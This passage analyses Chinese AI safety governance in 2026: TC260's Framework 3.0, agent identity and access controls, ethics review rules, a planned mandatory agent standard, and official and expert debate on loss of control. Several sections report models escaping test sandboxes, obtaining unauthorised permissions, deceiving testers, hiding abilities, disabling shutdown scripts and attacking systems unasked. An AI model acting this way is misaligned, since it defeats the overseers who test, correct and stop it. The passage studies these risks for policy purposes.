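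TC260 writes that the agent spontaneously forms an "intention" to attack (网络攻击意图). Investigators do not need to settle whether software can have intentions, since they can see from the logs that the agent tried passwords and entered a database. Intention matters more for the people involved, because criminal liability for hacking usually depends on what a person meant to do, and the shop's owner meant only to compare prices.

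A second box explains how an error in reasoning can become an attack. Agents can now use networks, run programs and change files. If the limits on their behaviour, the isolation of the test environment and live monitoring are too weak, strange reasoning may lead directly to a real action. TC260 reports that in research and tests, advanced models repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, escaped their test environments and connected to outside networks. Completing a simulated attack on request shows only that a model has the skill, but leaving the test environment without permission is more worrying because it shows that a model may use such skills unasked.

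A real case could fall under both this section and section 2.1.1(d). The developer should then change the model, and the company using it should restrict the model's network access. During a laboratory test, one company usually has both responsibilities.

### The life of an agent under Appendix 2

Appendix 2 is a risk management framework for agents. It takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, three times as many as the appendix on risk grading. OhmyNews compares the framework's main requirements to the way an employer hires staff, delegates work, approves decisions and handles departures.

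| Stage | Requirement, according to OhmyNews | Example: a furniture maker's purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A unique identity | The agent has its own account and does not use a manager's |
| Delegation | The least access needed for the task | It can read stock levels and prepare orders, but cannot see salaries |
| Operation | Human approval of high-risk actions | A manager approves large payments and new suppliers |
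| Retirement | Withdrawal of credentials and removal of leftover processes | The company cancels its passwords and stops its scheduled orders |

This illustrative example shows how the stages support each other. Because the agent has its own identity, the company can tell its records apart from a manager's. This helps the company find out what happened after a bad order and cancel the right account, though it does not prevent the order. OhmyNews links this stage to China's existing guidance on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026. Yesky's *工信部为智能体终端立规* reports that the industry ministry has also called for agents on phones and similar devices to carry a unique identity code.

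Limited access is probably the most useful of the four requirements, because it reduces the damage whatever the cause. If an attacker hijacks the purchasing agent, the agent still cannot reveal salaries it cannot read. The same limit helps if the agent misunderstands an instruction. But it works less well against the behaviour in section 2.1.1(d), since a model that can obtain permissions without authorisation may get around the limit. The company would also have to protect the system that grants the permissions and watch for unexpected changes.

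The value of human approval depends on the information the person gets. The law firm gives the example of a finance assistant that relies on a forged invoice and recommends an urgent payment. The manager trusts its explanation and approves the transfer. The records show a human decision, but all the manager's information came from the agent. Calling the supplier would be a better check than rereading the agent's summary. The problem applies beyond Appendix 2, because the policy on agents that the CAC and two other authorities issued in May 2026 also reserves final decisions for users.

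Companies may easily neglect the last stage. An agent may have several passwords, scheduled tasks and connections to other services, and some of these may stay active after the company stops using it. The comparison with staff helps because many employers already have a procedure for collecting keys and closing accounts when someone leaves.

The comparison fails in other respects. A company can run a thousand copies of one agent and has to decide whether each needs its own identity. If they share one, the records may not show which copy made a mistake. Unlike a person who leaves, an agent can also have a copy on another server, and cancelling its passwords would not delete that copy. The copy would lose access to the company's systems but might still cause harm elsewhere.

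OhmyNews concludes that China now treats agents as actors within an organisation rather than as tools, and that its governance now centres on the actor instead of the model. This describes Appendix 2 well but overstates the change in the Framework as a whole. TC260 still lists many model faults, and its guidelines still assign work to the people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI. An agent can have an identity number without being legally responsible, and its owner or supplier would still have to pay for any damage it caused.

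### The regulatory sandbox

Section 4.3 calls for a "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" regulatory sandbox. This is a legal arrangement in which companies try out new products under supervision and with some relief from the usual rules, and the trials may include real customers. The term is confusing because the Framework also refers to test sandboxes, which are isolated software environments that should keep a system away from customers.

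The first principle explains the sandbox's purpose, which is to give new products room for error and correction as long as the authorities can control the risk. Li Yangchun, from one of the institutes that drafted the Framework, gives the same reason in China National Radio's report and presents the sandbox as part of a policy that weighs development and safety equally. OhmyNews reports that the arrangement includes entry criteria for each sector and conditions for exemption from liability.

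Suppose a company wants to test a nursing robot. The health authority might allow a trial in one ward, require a nurse to be present, and end it if the robot drops a patient. The company would learn how the robot behaves with real people, and officials would learn what rules it needs. The robot's risk level could help determine the trial's size and level of supervision.

The exemption from liability is the most delicate part. If it covers only official penalties, companies may report mistakes more readily, but if it also covers compensation, an injured patient would bear the cost of an experiment that benefits the company. TC260 cannot create either exemption by itself, since the Framework is not law. A regulator can agree not to use some of its powers to punish, but a patient's right to compensation comes from legislation.

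Sandboxes work best for products whose failures stay small. A nursing robot in one ward can injure only the people near it. Limiting the number of users protects much less against a powerful model that can break into outside systems, because it could do serious harm with one user, or with none during a test. Such a model would need a secure technical environment before any regulatory experiment began.

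### Loss of control in three versions

The Straits Times (2026), in its version of the Reuters report also carried by The Standard, describes Framework 1.0 as the first Chinese AI safety framework to include an explicit future scenario of lost control. A commentary published on the CAC's website after the 2025 revision referred to AI "breaking loose". In Framework 3.0, TC260 addresses loss of control in the preface, the principles, the inherent risks and the section on cyberattacks rather than in a single passage, and still lists complete escape from human control among the derivative risks.

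| Version and location | Wording | Cause described | Matching measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0: ethical risks of applications, 3.2.4(c) | AI may in future acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try "to seize control from humans" | Fast development of AI | Emergency controls in key sectors; general governance measures |
| 2.0: derivative risks and the fifth principle | Much the same list, after an unexpected leap in intelligence that "cannot be excluded" | A sudden leap in intelligence | Circuit breakers and one-click control; final human decisions at critical stages |
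| 3.0: inherent risks, 2.1.1(d), and the first box | Models may take permissions, deceive testers or refuse instructions; some have resisted shutdown or broken into real systems | Pursuit of a task or goal | Safeguards for inherent risks (3.1); monitoring, warnings and emergency response (1.5) |
| 3.0: cyberattacks, 2.2.3(c), and the second box | Agents may attack outside systems without an order | Pursuit of a legitimate task; weak limits, isolation and monitoring | Safeguards for application risks (3.2); for agents, limited access and human approval (Appendix 2, as OhmyNews reports) |
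| 3.0: preface and the derivative class | AI may break away from human control | Self-accelerating development | Safeguards for derivative risks (3.3); laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response (1.5) |

The concern has moved only partly from a remote possibility to an observed fault. TC260 reports that AI has resisted shutdown, behaved deceptively in tests and carried out unauthorised attacks. It still writes that AI "may" break away from human control altogether, and the preface treats the loss of control over AI's development as an open question.

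The observed behaviour also differs somewhat from what TC260 had predicted. Of the five possibilities on the 2024 list, only acquiring outside resources appears in section 2.1.1(d). The first box describes models that hid their abilities or disabled a shutdown script, but none that copied themselves, became self-aware or tried to take power. Neither of the behaviours it describes was on the 2024 list, so an inspector who used the list to look for early signs of lost control could have missed both.

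## Binding rules and standards on the same risks

Companies don't have to follow Framework 3.0, even its passages on models that disable their own shutdown scripts, but Chinese regulators have addressed some of the same risks in texts with more legal force. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other departments now require ethics reviews for some AI research, and these reviews cover several matters from the 2021 Norms. The CAC requires providers of generative AI to test their models, and it oversees a mandatory standard for AI agents that TC260 is preparing. These rules don't get their legal authority from the Norms or the Framework. They share mostly vocabulary with the two documents and, on the safety side, some drafters.

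### Ethics review from 2022 to 2026

In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on strengthening the governance of science and technology ethics. MIIT, in its official explanation of the 2026 measures, calls these opinions the "top-level design" for later rules. The law firm Han Kun's guide *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (2023) describes the ethics documents of those years as mostly general guidance, with few provisions that anyone could put into practice.

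MOST's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) introduced the procedures, which apply to every science and took effect on 1 December 2023. Under Article 2 of the Chinese text, researchers need a review if they work with human participants or laboratory animals, or if their work may threaten health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. An AI project could need a review because it poses one of these risks, or because it uses personal data and so counts as work with human participants.

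Rules written for AI followed. MIIT released a draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), in August 2025 and the final version, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), in April 2026. Sheehan dates the final regulation to 2025, when only the draft existed. The final text is dated 20 March, and under Article 37 it took effect on the day of issue. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls it a "trial guideline", which understates a text with duties, deadlines and a clause on penalties.

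### Who needs a committee

Article 9 of the 2026 measures refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 measures, which requires organisations in AI, medicine or the life sciences to set up an ethics committee if their research touches ethically sensitive fields. Other organisations may set one up if they need it. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) therefore overstates the duty when it says that all universities, research institutions and companies that develop AI must have a committee.

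The 2025 draft required organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" to have a committee, so it might have applied to a large company with harmless projects but not to a small one with risky projects. The final version's test is better because it depends on the research.

The review requirement applies to more organisations than the committee requirement does. Article 2 covers AI research and development in China that may create ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Organisations without a suitable committee, and researchers without an employer, must send such projects to an outside service centre. The final version prohibits the same centre from both reviewing and re-examining a project, a safeguard missing from the draft.

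Article 2 includes the word "research", so the measures, unlike TC260's risk grading, can apply to a model that is still in training. This makes it the most important word in the article for loss of control.

### What the reviewers examine

The project head submits a plan, a risk assessment and a signed promise to follow research ethics. The plan covers algorithms, data sources, test methods and expected users. A full review needs at least five committee members, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The members consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy.

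Under controllability, the reviewers ask whether the system can cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference. They also ask whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the developers have plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies. This is an advance on the 2021 Norms, which had a control clause but assigned nobody to check compliance with it. A committee can reject a project if the answers are poor, and under Article 17 it can suspend or end an approved project if the risks change.

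Most of the evidence the committees review consists of documents, so a committee can approve a plan for stopping a model without seeing anyone stop it. The ten departments did not tell reviewers to look for deception, self-copying or resistance to shutdown. A committee with good engineers might ask for such tests anyway, but one made up mainly of the company's own managers probably would not.

The departments also narrowed the risk assessment, which for catastrophic risk is the most important difference between the draft and the final version. The draft required applicants to assess risks from the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, but the final version mentions only its expected application. Suppose a company develops a model that designs molecules and expects drug makers to use it. Under the draft, the company would have had to consider the risk that a customer would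 use the model to design a poison. Under the final version, it could leave this risk out of its submission, although the reviewers still weigh the project's risks against its benefits and could raise it themselves. MIIT does not discuss the change in its explanation.

### Projects that need a second review

An annex lists three types of project that need re-examination by outside experts:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
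- models, applications and systems that can mobilise the public or guide its opinions;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The organisation applies for the re-examination after its project has passed the first review. Companies owned by the central government apply to the relevant ministry, and most others apply to the provincial authorities. The experts check whether the first opinion was compliant and reasonable. The committee or service centre then makes the final decision based on their advice.

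A company that builds an autonomous system for dispatching ambulances would clearly need this second review. The annex does not mention weapons knowledge, computing power or general ability, so a frontier model such as a powerful chatbot would most likely qualify because it can influence public opinion. CSET's introduction to its translation of the draft helps to explain this. It says the reviews are meant to confirm that technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the "Party-led social order".

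Even then, the chatbot's developer may avoid the expert review. Article 26 lets a project skip it if the project is already subject to registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes or generative AI, provided that those procedures cover ethics. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI rules, explains that services with recommendation algorithms or synthetic content must file their algorithms if they can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The exemption therefore closely fits the second type of project. MIIT presents it as a way to lighten the burden on companies, and it does avoid duplicate work. But it could also mean that the developers of China's most capable chatbots never have to explain to an outside ethics expert how they would stop one.

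### The deadlines in the draft and the final text

The ten departments kept every time limit from the draft.

| Step | Time limit, August 2025 and April 2026 |
|---|---|
| First decision | 30 days after acceptance, longer in complex cases |
| Appeal | 3 working days to file; a new decision within 7 working days if the grounds are sufficient |
| Expert re-examination | 30 days after the application |
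| Follow-up reviews | Generally at most 12 months apart |
| Follow-up reviews for projects in the annex | Generally at most 6 months apart |
| Emergency review | Generally within 72 hours |
| Emergency review before an expert re-examination | Generally within 36 hours |

The company with the ambulance system might wait two months for approval and would then face a follow-up review about twice a year. During an epidemic, its committee could do the first review in 36 hours.

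The 72-hour limit speeds up the approval of projects during a public emergency and does not apply to an AI system that gets out of control. In that case, the head of the project must report the changed risk "promptly" to the committee or service centre, with no limit in hours, and Article 17 does not mention the government. If a model copied itself to outside servers, the project head might first report it to a five-member committee in the same building.

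### Sanctions and enforcement

The measures contain no fines of their own. Under Article 32, investigators apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Progress of Science and Technology. The draft had named only the last. A laboratory that skips its review is most likely to face action under the science law, on which the measures are based. The other three laws give investigators additional grounds for action if, for example, the project also leaks medical records.

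The text has an ordinary ministry document number, whereas a departmental rule needs a signed order, so it probably ranks a step below such a rule despite the title "measures". The departments may have had little choice but to rely on penalties in existing statutes, because ministries cannot easily create new ones in a document at that level.

It is too early to judge enforcement because officials are still building the system. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports a trial that starts in provinces with national pilot zones for AI. The trial should produce specialist institutions, more than five standards and a database of risk cases, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026). MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that a research institute under MIIT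 was still preparing its own service centre in August. Until such centres open, a small company without a committee may have trouble finding anyone to review its project.

### The Norms' words in the 2026 measures

Article 1 of the measures cites the science law, the 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures as the legal basis. It does not cite the 2021 Norms, and MIIT's account of the background also omits them.

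Some of the wording, however, is the same as in the 2021 Norms. Article 3 lists seven principles. The first five repeat the list for all sciences in the 2023 measures, and Article 3 adds two for AI: 保护隐私安全 (protecting privacy and security) and 确保可控可信 (ensuring controllability and trustworthiness). Both match headings in the 2021 Norms character for character. Article 1 also repeats the phrase 促进公平、公正、和谐、安全 (promoting fairness, justice, harmony and *anquan*) from Article 1 of the Norms.

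Any one of these phrases could be a coincidence, but together they make it likely that the drafters consulted the Norms or a text that had borrowed from them. The 2026 measures omit the Norms' more demanding provisions: a right for people to halt an AI system at any time, limits on officials who abuse their power over AI, and a duty on suppliers to help the authorities intervene. The closest equivalent is the reviewers' question about whether users can intervene.

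### Generative AI services and the Cybersecurity Law

TC260's requirements for generative AI services come from the Interim Measures of 2023. The requirements cannot come from the Framework, because the committee published them six months before Framework 1.0. They have since become a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force from November 2025.

The tests that a model must pass before the CAC registers it only partly cover extreme risks. A tester can use a bank of questions to find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent. This method is of little use for testing whether an AI agent would copy itself, because the tester would have to give it tools and watch what it did.

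The National People's Congress Standing Committee added AI safety to the Cybersecurity Law in an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 directs the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethics norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It places no duties on companies, so they cannot violate it. The phrase "ethics norms" (伦理规范) also appears in the title of the 2021 Norms, but the article uses it in a general sense and mentions neither the Norms nor the Framework. The article is probably most useful to ministries, which can cite it as grounds for new rules.

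### The agent policy of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT issued a policy on AI agents. It defines an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, according to the legal commentary *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (Zhao Jingwu, 2026). The three authorities named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. *The Standard* reports that developers should become better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They should also guard against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities.

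Outlook India describes the document as "new rules" for agents that bypass safeguards or escape their test environments. Its Chinese title uses the term "implementation opinions" (实施意见), a form that officials normally use to set policy. Such opinions carry less force than a departmental rule, and a company that ignored the document would probably not face a penalty under it alone.

The link with the Framework is fairly close. The authorities want users to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and to keep the final say, much as TC260 recommended in Framework 2.0, which the CAC also guided. Neither Zhao Jingwu nor the press reports mention a citation, so it is safest to conclude only that the two texts share an idea and a regulator.

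One part of the policy has moved quickly towards compulsion. 马 (2026) reports in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that the authorities called for companies to adopt national standards on how agents connect to one another. The resulting series, GB/Z 185-2026, includes documents on identity codes and on how agents use tools, but GB/Z texts are only guidance. More than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University, helped write the series.

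In November 2026, however, MIIT explained a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with pre-installed agents. Yesky reports that such devices must pass checks on their agents during network-access testing, and that the agents should have identity codes based on the GB/Z series. To upgrade an agent on devices already in use, a company must send MIIT a plan covering the timing, scale and data protection measures. It then reports the results, and experts assess them before the full release. Within months and without a new law, guidance on agent identity thus became part of a test that devices must pass before sale.

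TC260 has kept publishing voluntary guidance on agents alongside these measures. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026) reports that the committee issued guidelines on 1 July for organisations that deploy or use agents. Later that month, it asked for comments on a draft standard that recommends identity checks and access controls for interactions between agents, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026).

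### The mandatory standard for agents

The mandatory standard could have much more force than any of this guidance. The Standardization Administration approved the project, 智能体应用安全基本要求 (basic safety requirements for agent applications), on 27 June 2026 (国家标准委, 2026). The CAC is responsible for the standard and TC260 is to prepare it. The lead drafters are China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response centre.

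The notice allows 18 months, so the drafters should finish around the end of 2027. No draft for public comment appears to have come out by early December 2026. Companies will probably get time to adapt after publication, so the standard may not bind anyone before 2028. By then TC260 should have revised the Framework once more, if it keeps to its annual schedule.

A Xinhua report from July gives the best indication of what the standard will contain. It will cover agents offered to the public, and the drafters want to turn broad safety limits into requirements that inspectors can test. The report lists the main dangers as leaked information, uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools and agents departing from the user's intention. Apart from the leaks, these are close to the agent risks in Framework 3.0, which came out two months later. The emergency response centre also led the drafting of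 Framework 2.0. The standard may well become the main way the Framework's advice on agents, including parts of Appendix 2, gains legal force, though nobody can confirm that without a draft.

The standard covers only products offered to the public, so a travel-booking agent on a phone would have to meet it. An agent in a power grid's control room might not, because the public cannot use it, although other rules for critical infrastructure would still apply. A model in a laboratory would also fall outside the standard. Kimi K3 was being tested, not used by a customer, when it bypassed its sandbox.

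| Text | Force in December 2026 | Link to the Norms or the Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on science ethics, 2022 | Party and government policy | Separate origin, in policy for all sciences |
| Science ethics review measures, 2023 | Duties, with a committee required in sensitive fields | Rest on the science law and the 2022 opinions |
| AI ethics review measures, 2026 | Duties, with penalties from four statutes | Share wording with the Norms but do not cite them |
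| Generative AI requirements, 2024, and GB/T 45654-2025 | Voluntary, but useful for registration with the CAC | Older than the Framework; serve the Interim Measures of 2023 |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Law, with tasks for the state only | Names neither |
| Agent policy, May 2026 | Policy opinions | Shares Framework 2.0's idea of final human decisions; no reported citation |
| Mandatory agent standard | In preparation | Same committee, a shared drafter and similar risks |

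### Catastrophic risks under guidance alone

The clearest gap in the binding rules concerns AI help with weapons of mass destruction. TC260 has advised developers since 2024 to exclude weapons data from training, but none of the binding AI rules above requires this. Criminal law applies to a person who makes a nerve agent, and the CAC's tests may catch a chatbot that explains the method. But no rule requires developers to measure how much their models would help a beginner make such a weapon, and applicants don't have to discuss the question because the final ethics measures dropped misuse from the risk assessment.

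Binding rules partly cover loss of control in a laboratory. Developers may need an ethics review, with a monitoring plan and an emergency plan. All more specific measures are still advisory, including the circuit breakers in Framework 2.0 and the safeguards in Framework 3.0 against models that deceive their testers. No binding text sets a capability level at which developers must stop training. There are also no binding rules on recursive self-improvement, which TC260 first raised in September 2026, or on the release of open models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

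Among the extreme risks, binding rules seem most likely to catch up with attacks by agents. Zhao Jingwu argues that uncontrolled agents create an imbalance between attack and defence, because an agent can look for vulnerabilities, try passwords and write phishing emails without tiring, while defenders still depend on human labour. The mandatory standard should at least limit what public agents can access. For now, companies are relying on their own promises, such as the pact reported in 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026).

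Regulators have moved faster on emotional dependence, which TC260 listed among the derivative risks in 2025. Han Kun's *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026) explains that binding measures on AI services that imitate people took effect on 15 July 2026. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that in December MIIT proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots, which would let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. This order of priorities is understandable, because lonely customers and chatbots that encourage attachment are already common, and an inspector can check in a shop whether a robot's emotional mode turns off.

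China's new five-year plan for digital development foresees broader AI legislation, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* (2026). Zhao Jingwu says the plan also calls for better assessment and filing of agents. The plan aims to raise the adoption rate of agents and new smart devices from 40 percent in 2025 to more than 90 percent by 2030.

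## What Chinese officials, developers and analysts make of loss of control

The Chinese government promotes AI agents while warning that AI may get out of control. The two positions are compatible, because people will rely on agents only if the agents are dependable. But warnings take little effort, and they can make a government look responsible abroad or justify supervision that officials wanted for other reasons. Comparing what officials and companies have said with what they have done helps show how seriously TC260 meant the Framework's passages on extreme risk.

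### Official statements in 2026

The most specific warning came from the CAC's Wang Lihong, who spoke on 1 September about frontier models that escape their test environments, as Outlook India also reports. The risk was already real after that summer's break-in at Hugging Face and Kimi K3's escape from a British test sandbox, and Framework 3.0 described similar behaviour two weeks later. Her remarks suggest that the regulator follows technical reports closely, but her call for vigilance does not oblige developers to do anything.

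On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger the computer systems on which China's essential services depend. He wanted the country to tighten AI security across the board. Such models could be dangerous without any loss of control, since an operator could order one to attack a Chinese power station. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has the same concern about Chinese models. He wants American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

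The foreign ministry was more general. On 15 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered questions about the alarm among American AI researchers. He called on countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent [AI] from getting out of control", ETV Bharat reports. He said that no single country or enterprise could find an effective solution alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role. He also mentioned "inherent and secondary risks", which are probably the Framework's inherent and derivative classes. China's diplomats therefore do use TC260's work to show that the country is acting. The timing helped them, because President Trump had dismissed the same warnings as a "global warming scam" a day earlier.

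Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that he wanted the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The 2021 Norms contain nearly the same phrase. Xi's use of it shows that human control is an official goal, but developers cannot tell from the phrase what to change in a model.

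### The case that the warnings guide policy

Wang Yingchun argues in a commentary published by the CAC that human control became the Framework's core aim in 2025. Sheehan and Singer make a more cautious case with better evidence. They consider the document mainly domestic and cite the technical standards that followed it.

TC260's later work has strengthened their argument. A government that wanted only to look responsible could have stopped at one sentence about AI seizing control, but TC260 went on to write about shutdown scripts and the permissions and memories of AI agents, details with little diplomatic value. It is also preparing the mandatory standard for agents, which Brian Tse, the founder of the research group Concordia AI, expects to be the first of its kind in the world. The standard will cost companies money, and it applies to products that the government is eager to spread.

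Chinese regulators have also held up products before. In 2023 companies delayed launching chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and they released several major ones after the rules took effect that August. The delay shows that officials can accept a commercial cost, though not necessarily to prevent loss of control, since the 2023 rules were largely about content and data and few people expected that year's chatbots to escape.

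### The case that they are mainly presentation

China Media Project, which has doubts about the phrase "AI safety" in Chinese texts, comes closest to the opposite view. The same doubts apply to "control". To a Chinese regulator, a chatbot that accurately answers a question on a forbidden subject is in one sense already out of control, even though it did what its user asked. Registration, activity logs and identity codes for agents would help officials stop a runaway system, but also see what people do with AI, so an official might want all three without giving any thought to catastrophes.

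Industrial interests also play a part. Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect and adapt them. Hugging Face provided a good example when it used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate the July break-in because more restricted American models had proved less useful. The argument is sound, but it also helps sell Chinese models. The developers have less reason to advertise the risks of open models that TC260 has described.

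The diplomatic motive is the easiest to document. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China issued action plans on AI cooperation and on ethics, along with an initiative on connecting agents. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) interprets the cooperation plan as a signal that AI is not a zero-sum game and that China will share its gains. Zhu Xufeng of Tsinghua University told the conference that more than 60 frameworks for governing AI already existed, and he thought China's experience was particularly useful to other countries. A government with such ambitions needs a document to show other countries, and an English version of the Framework serves that purpose well.

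These motives don't rule out a real fear of losing control, but they help explain the Framework's omissions. A text written partly to reassure foreigners can mention weapons of mass destruction without requiring tests for weapons knowledge, and a government that wants its laboratories to catch up will be reluctant to tell them when to stop training. Concern for appearances is a poor explanation for the work on agents, because agents are already causing problems that cost companies money, foreign audiences pay little attention to permission settings, and the rules are becoming compulsory. The warnings about agents are therefore much better evidence of policy than the warnings about human survival.

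### The American call for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed him. The proposal was awkward for Chinese institutions, which had been warning about the same technology but did not want to fall further behind.

In its investigation *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accepted that there were legitimate safety concerns but accused the executives calling for a slowdown of trying to keep their hold on the market. Its best evidence was that their companies were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. This is a fair reason to doubt any promise to slow down, but not to doubt the danger, because a self-interested person can give an accurate warning. Altman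 has since said that his company did slow its internal work, and that doing so put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Senior Chinese experts gave a more considered answer at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Universities from Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore organised the forum, according to Xinhua's *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026). Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. He said "Development is paramount," according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays the South China Morning Post. He did not want regulators to curb progress over any single worry.

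Gao would still restrict systems that could exceed the limits of their design or rewrite their own goals, which is close to a definition of loss of control. He seems to share much of Amodei's fear but wants to limit particular systems rather than the pace of the whole field. To apply his rule, a regulator would need to recognise such a system in time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, cautioned that even the developers of leading models may not know beforehand when one will cross the limits set for it.

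Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist. He believes people can govern AI because it is an engineering system they built, and he wants companies to have a duty to report incidents. The comparison works for many ordinary failures but less well if Xue is right, because aircraft engineers usually know what speed and load a wing can bear before anyone flies on it. Jeff Wu, an engineer at Anthropic, described another difficulty at the Shanghai conference, according to HK01. Human drivers are dangerous but do not all swerve into pedestrians at once, whereas a single bad software update could make a whole fleet of cars fail within moments.

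### Brian Tse on shared risks and different priorities

Tse told reporters that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised", according to Outlook India. Americans often debate whether frontier AI threatens humanity's existence. Chinese policymakers have mostly treated AI as powerful but governable, and have tried to contain it with standards, regulation and state oversight.

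The Hong Kong panel supports him on recursive self-improvement: the panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with it, and TC260 had raised it in the preface to Framework 3.0. The agreement does not extend to the speed limit that Amodei's latest essay proposes for it. Experts who list the same risk may still disagree about nearly everything a government should do next. A Chinese expert who expects regulators to cope will want better tests and incident reports, while an American who doubts that anyone can cope in time will want to slow the work down.

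Tse was talking about experts, and officials may think differently. Chen Yixin would probably put foreign cyberattacks first. Regulators may still be most concerned about political content, which few American experts would put near the top of their lists. Priorities also affect spending. If a ministry can pay for only one testing centre, its priorities will determine whether the staff look for forbidden answers or for models that hide their abilities.

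Americans don't share a single position either. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's stated position that day was closer than Trump's to what many American researchers were asking for.

### The dialogue with the United States

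China and the United States have started to discuss these risks directly. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to the commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent led it. Xi and Trump then met in Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

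It is unclear whether it did. On 8 October the foreign ministry's Mao Ning declined to give a date and referred a reporter to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). In November both sides confirmed a session for the 27th, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). But The Free Press Journal, writing after the Hong Kong forum, still described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The 27 November session either did not take place or received very little publicity.

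The planned agenda is fairly technical. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also mentions testing methods and a direct alert channel. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Discussing that would be a good test of the Framework, because Chinese negotiators would have to decide whether to offer any of its voluntary safeguards as a commitment.

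China and the United States may find the incident channel harder to agree on than its purpose suggests. In late September, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) wrote in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* that the channel was still only a concept. The two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, or whether one side alone may set the threshold for a report. Gong Ke recommends that they align their definitions of an AI accident and then list the incidents that each must report.

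Figures cited by Wang Zhiyuan show why the definition matters. The British research group CLTR had recorded 1,664 cases of AI getting out of control by August, 306 of them in July. An urgent warning could get lost among trivial ones if governments reported every case. But if each government reported only what it considered serious, it could keep quiet about any incident that embarrassed its own companies.

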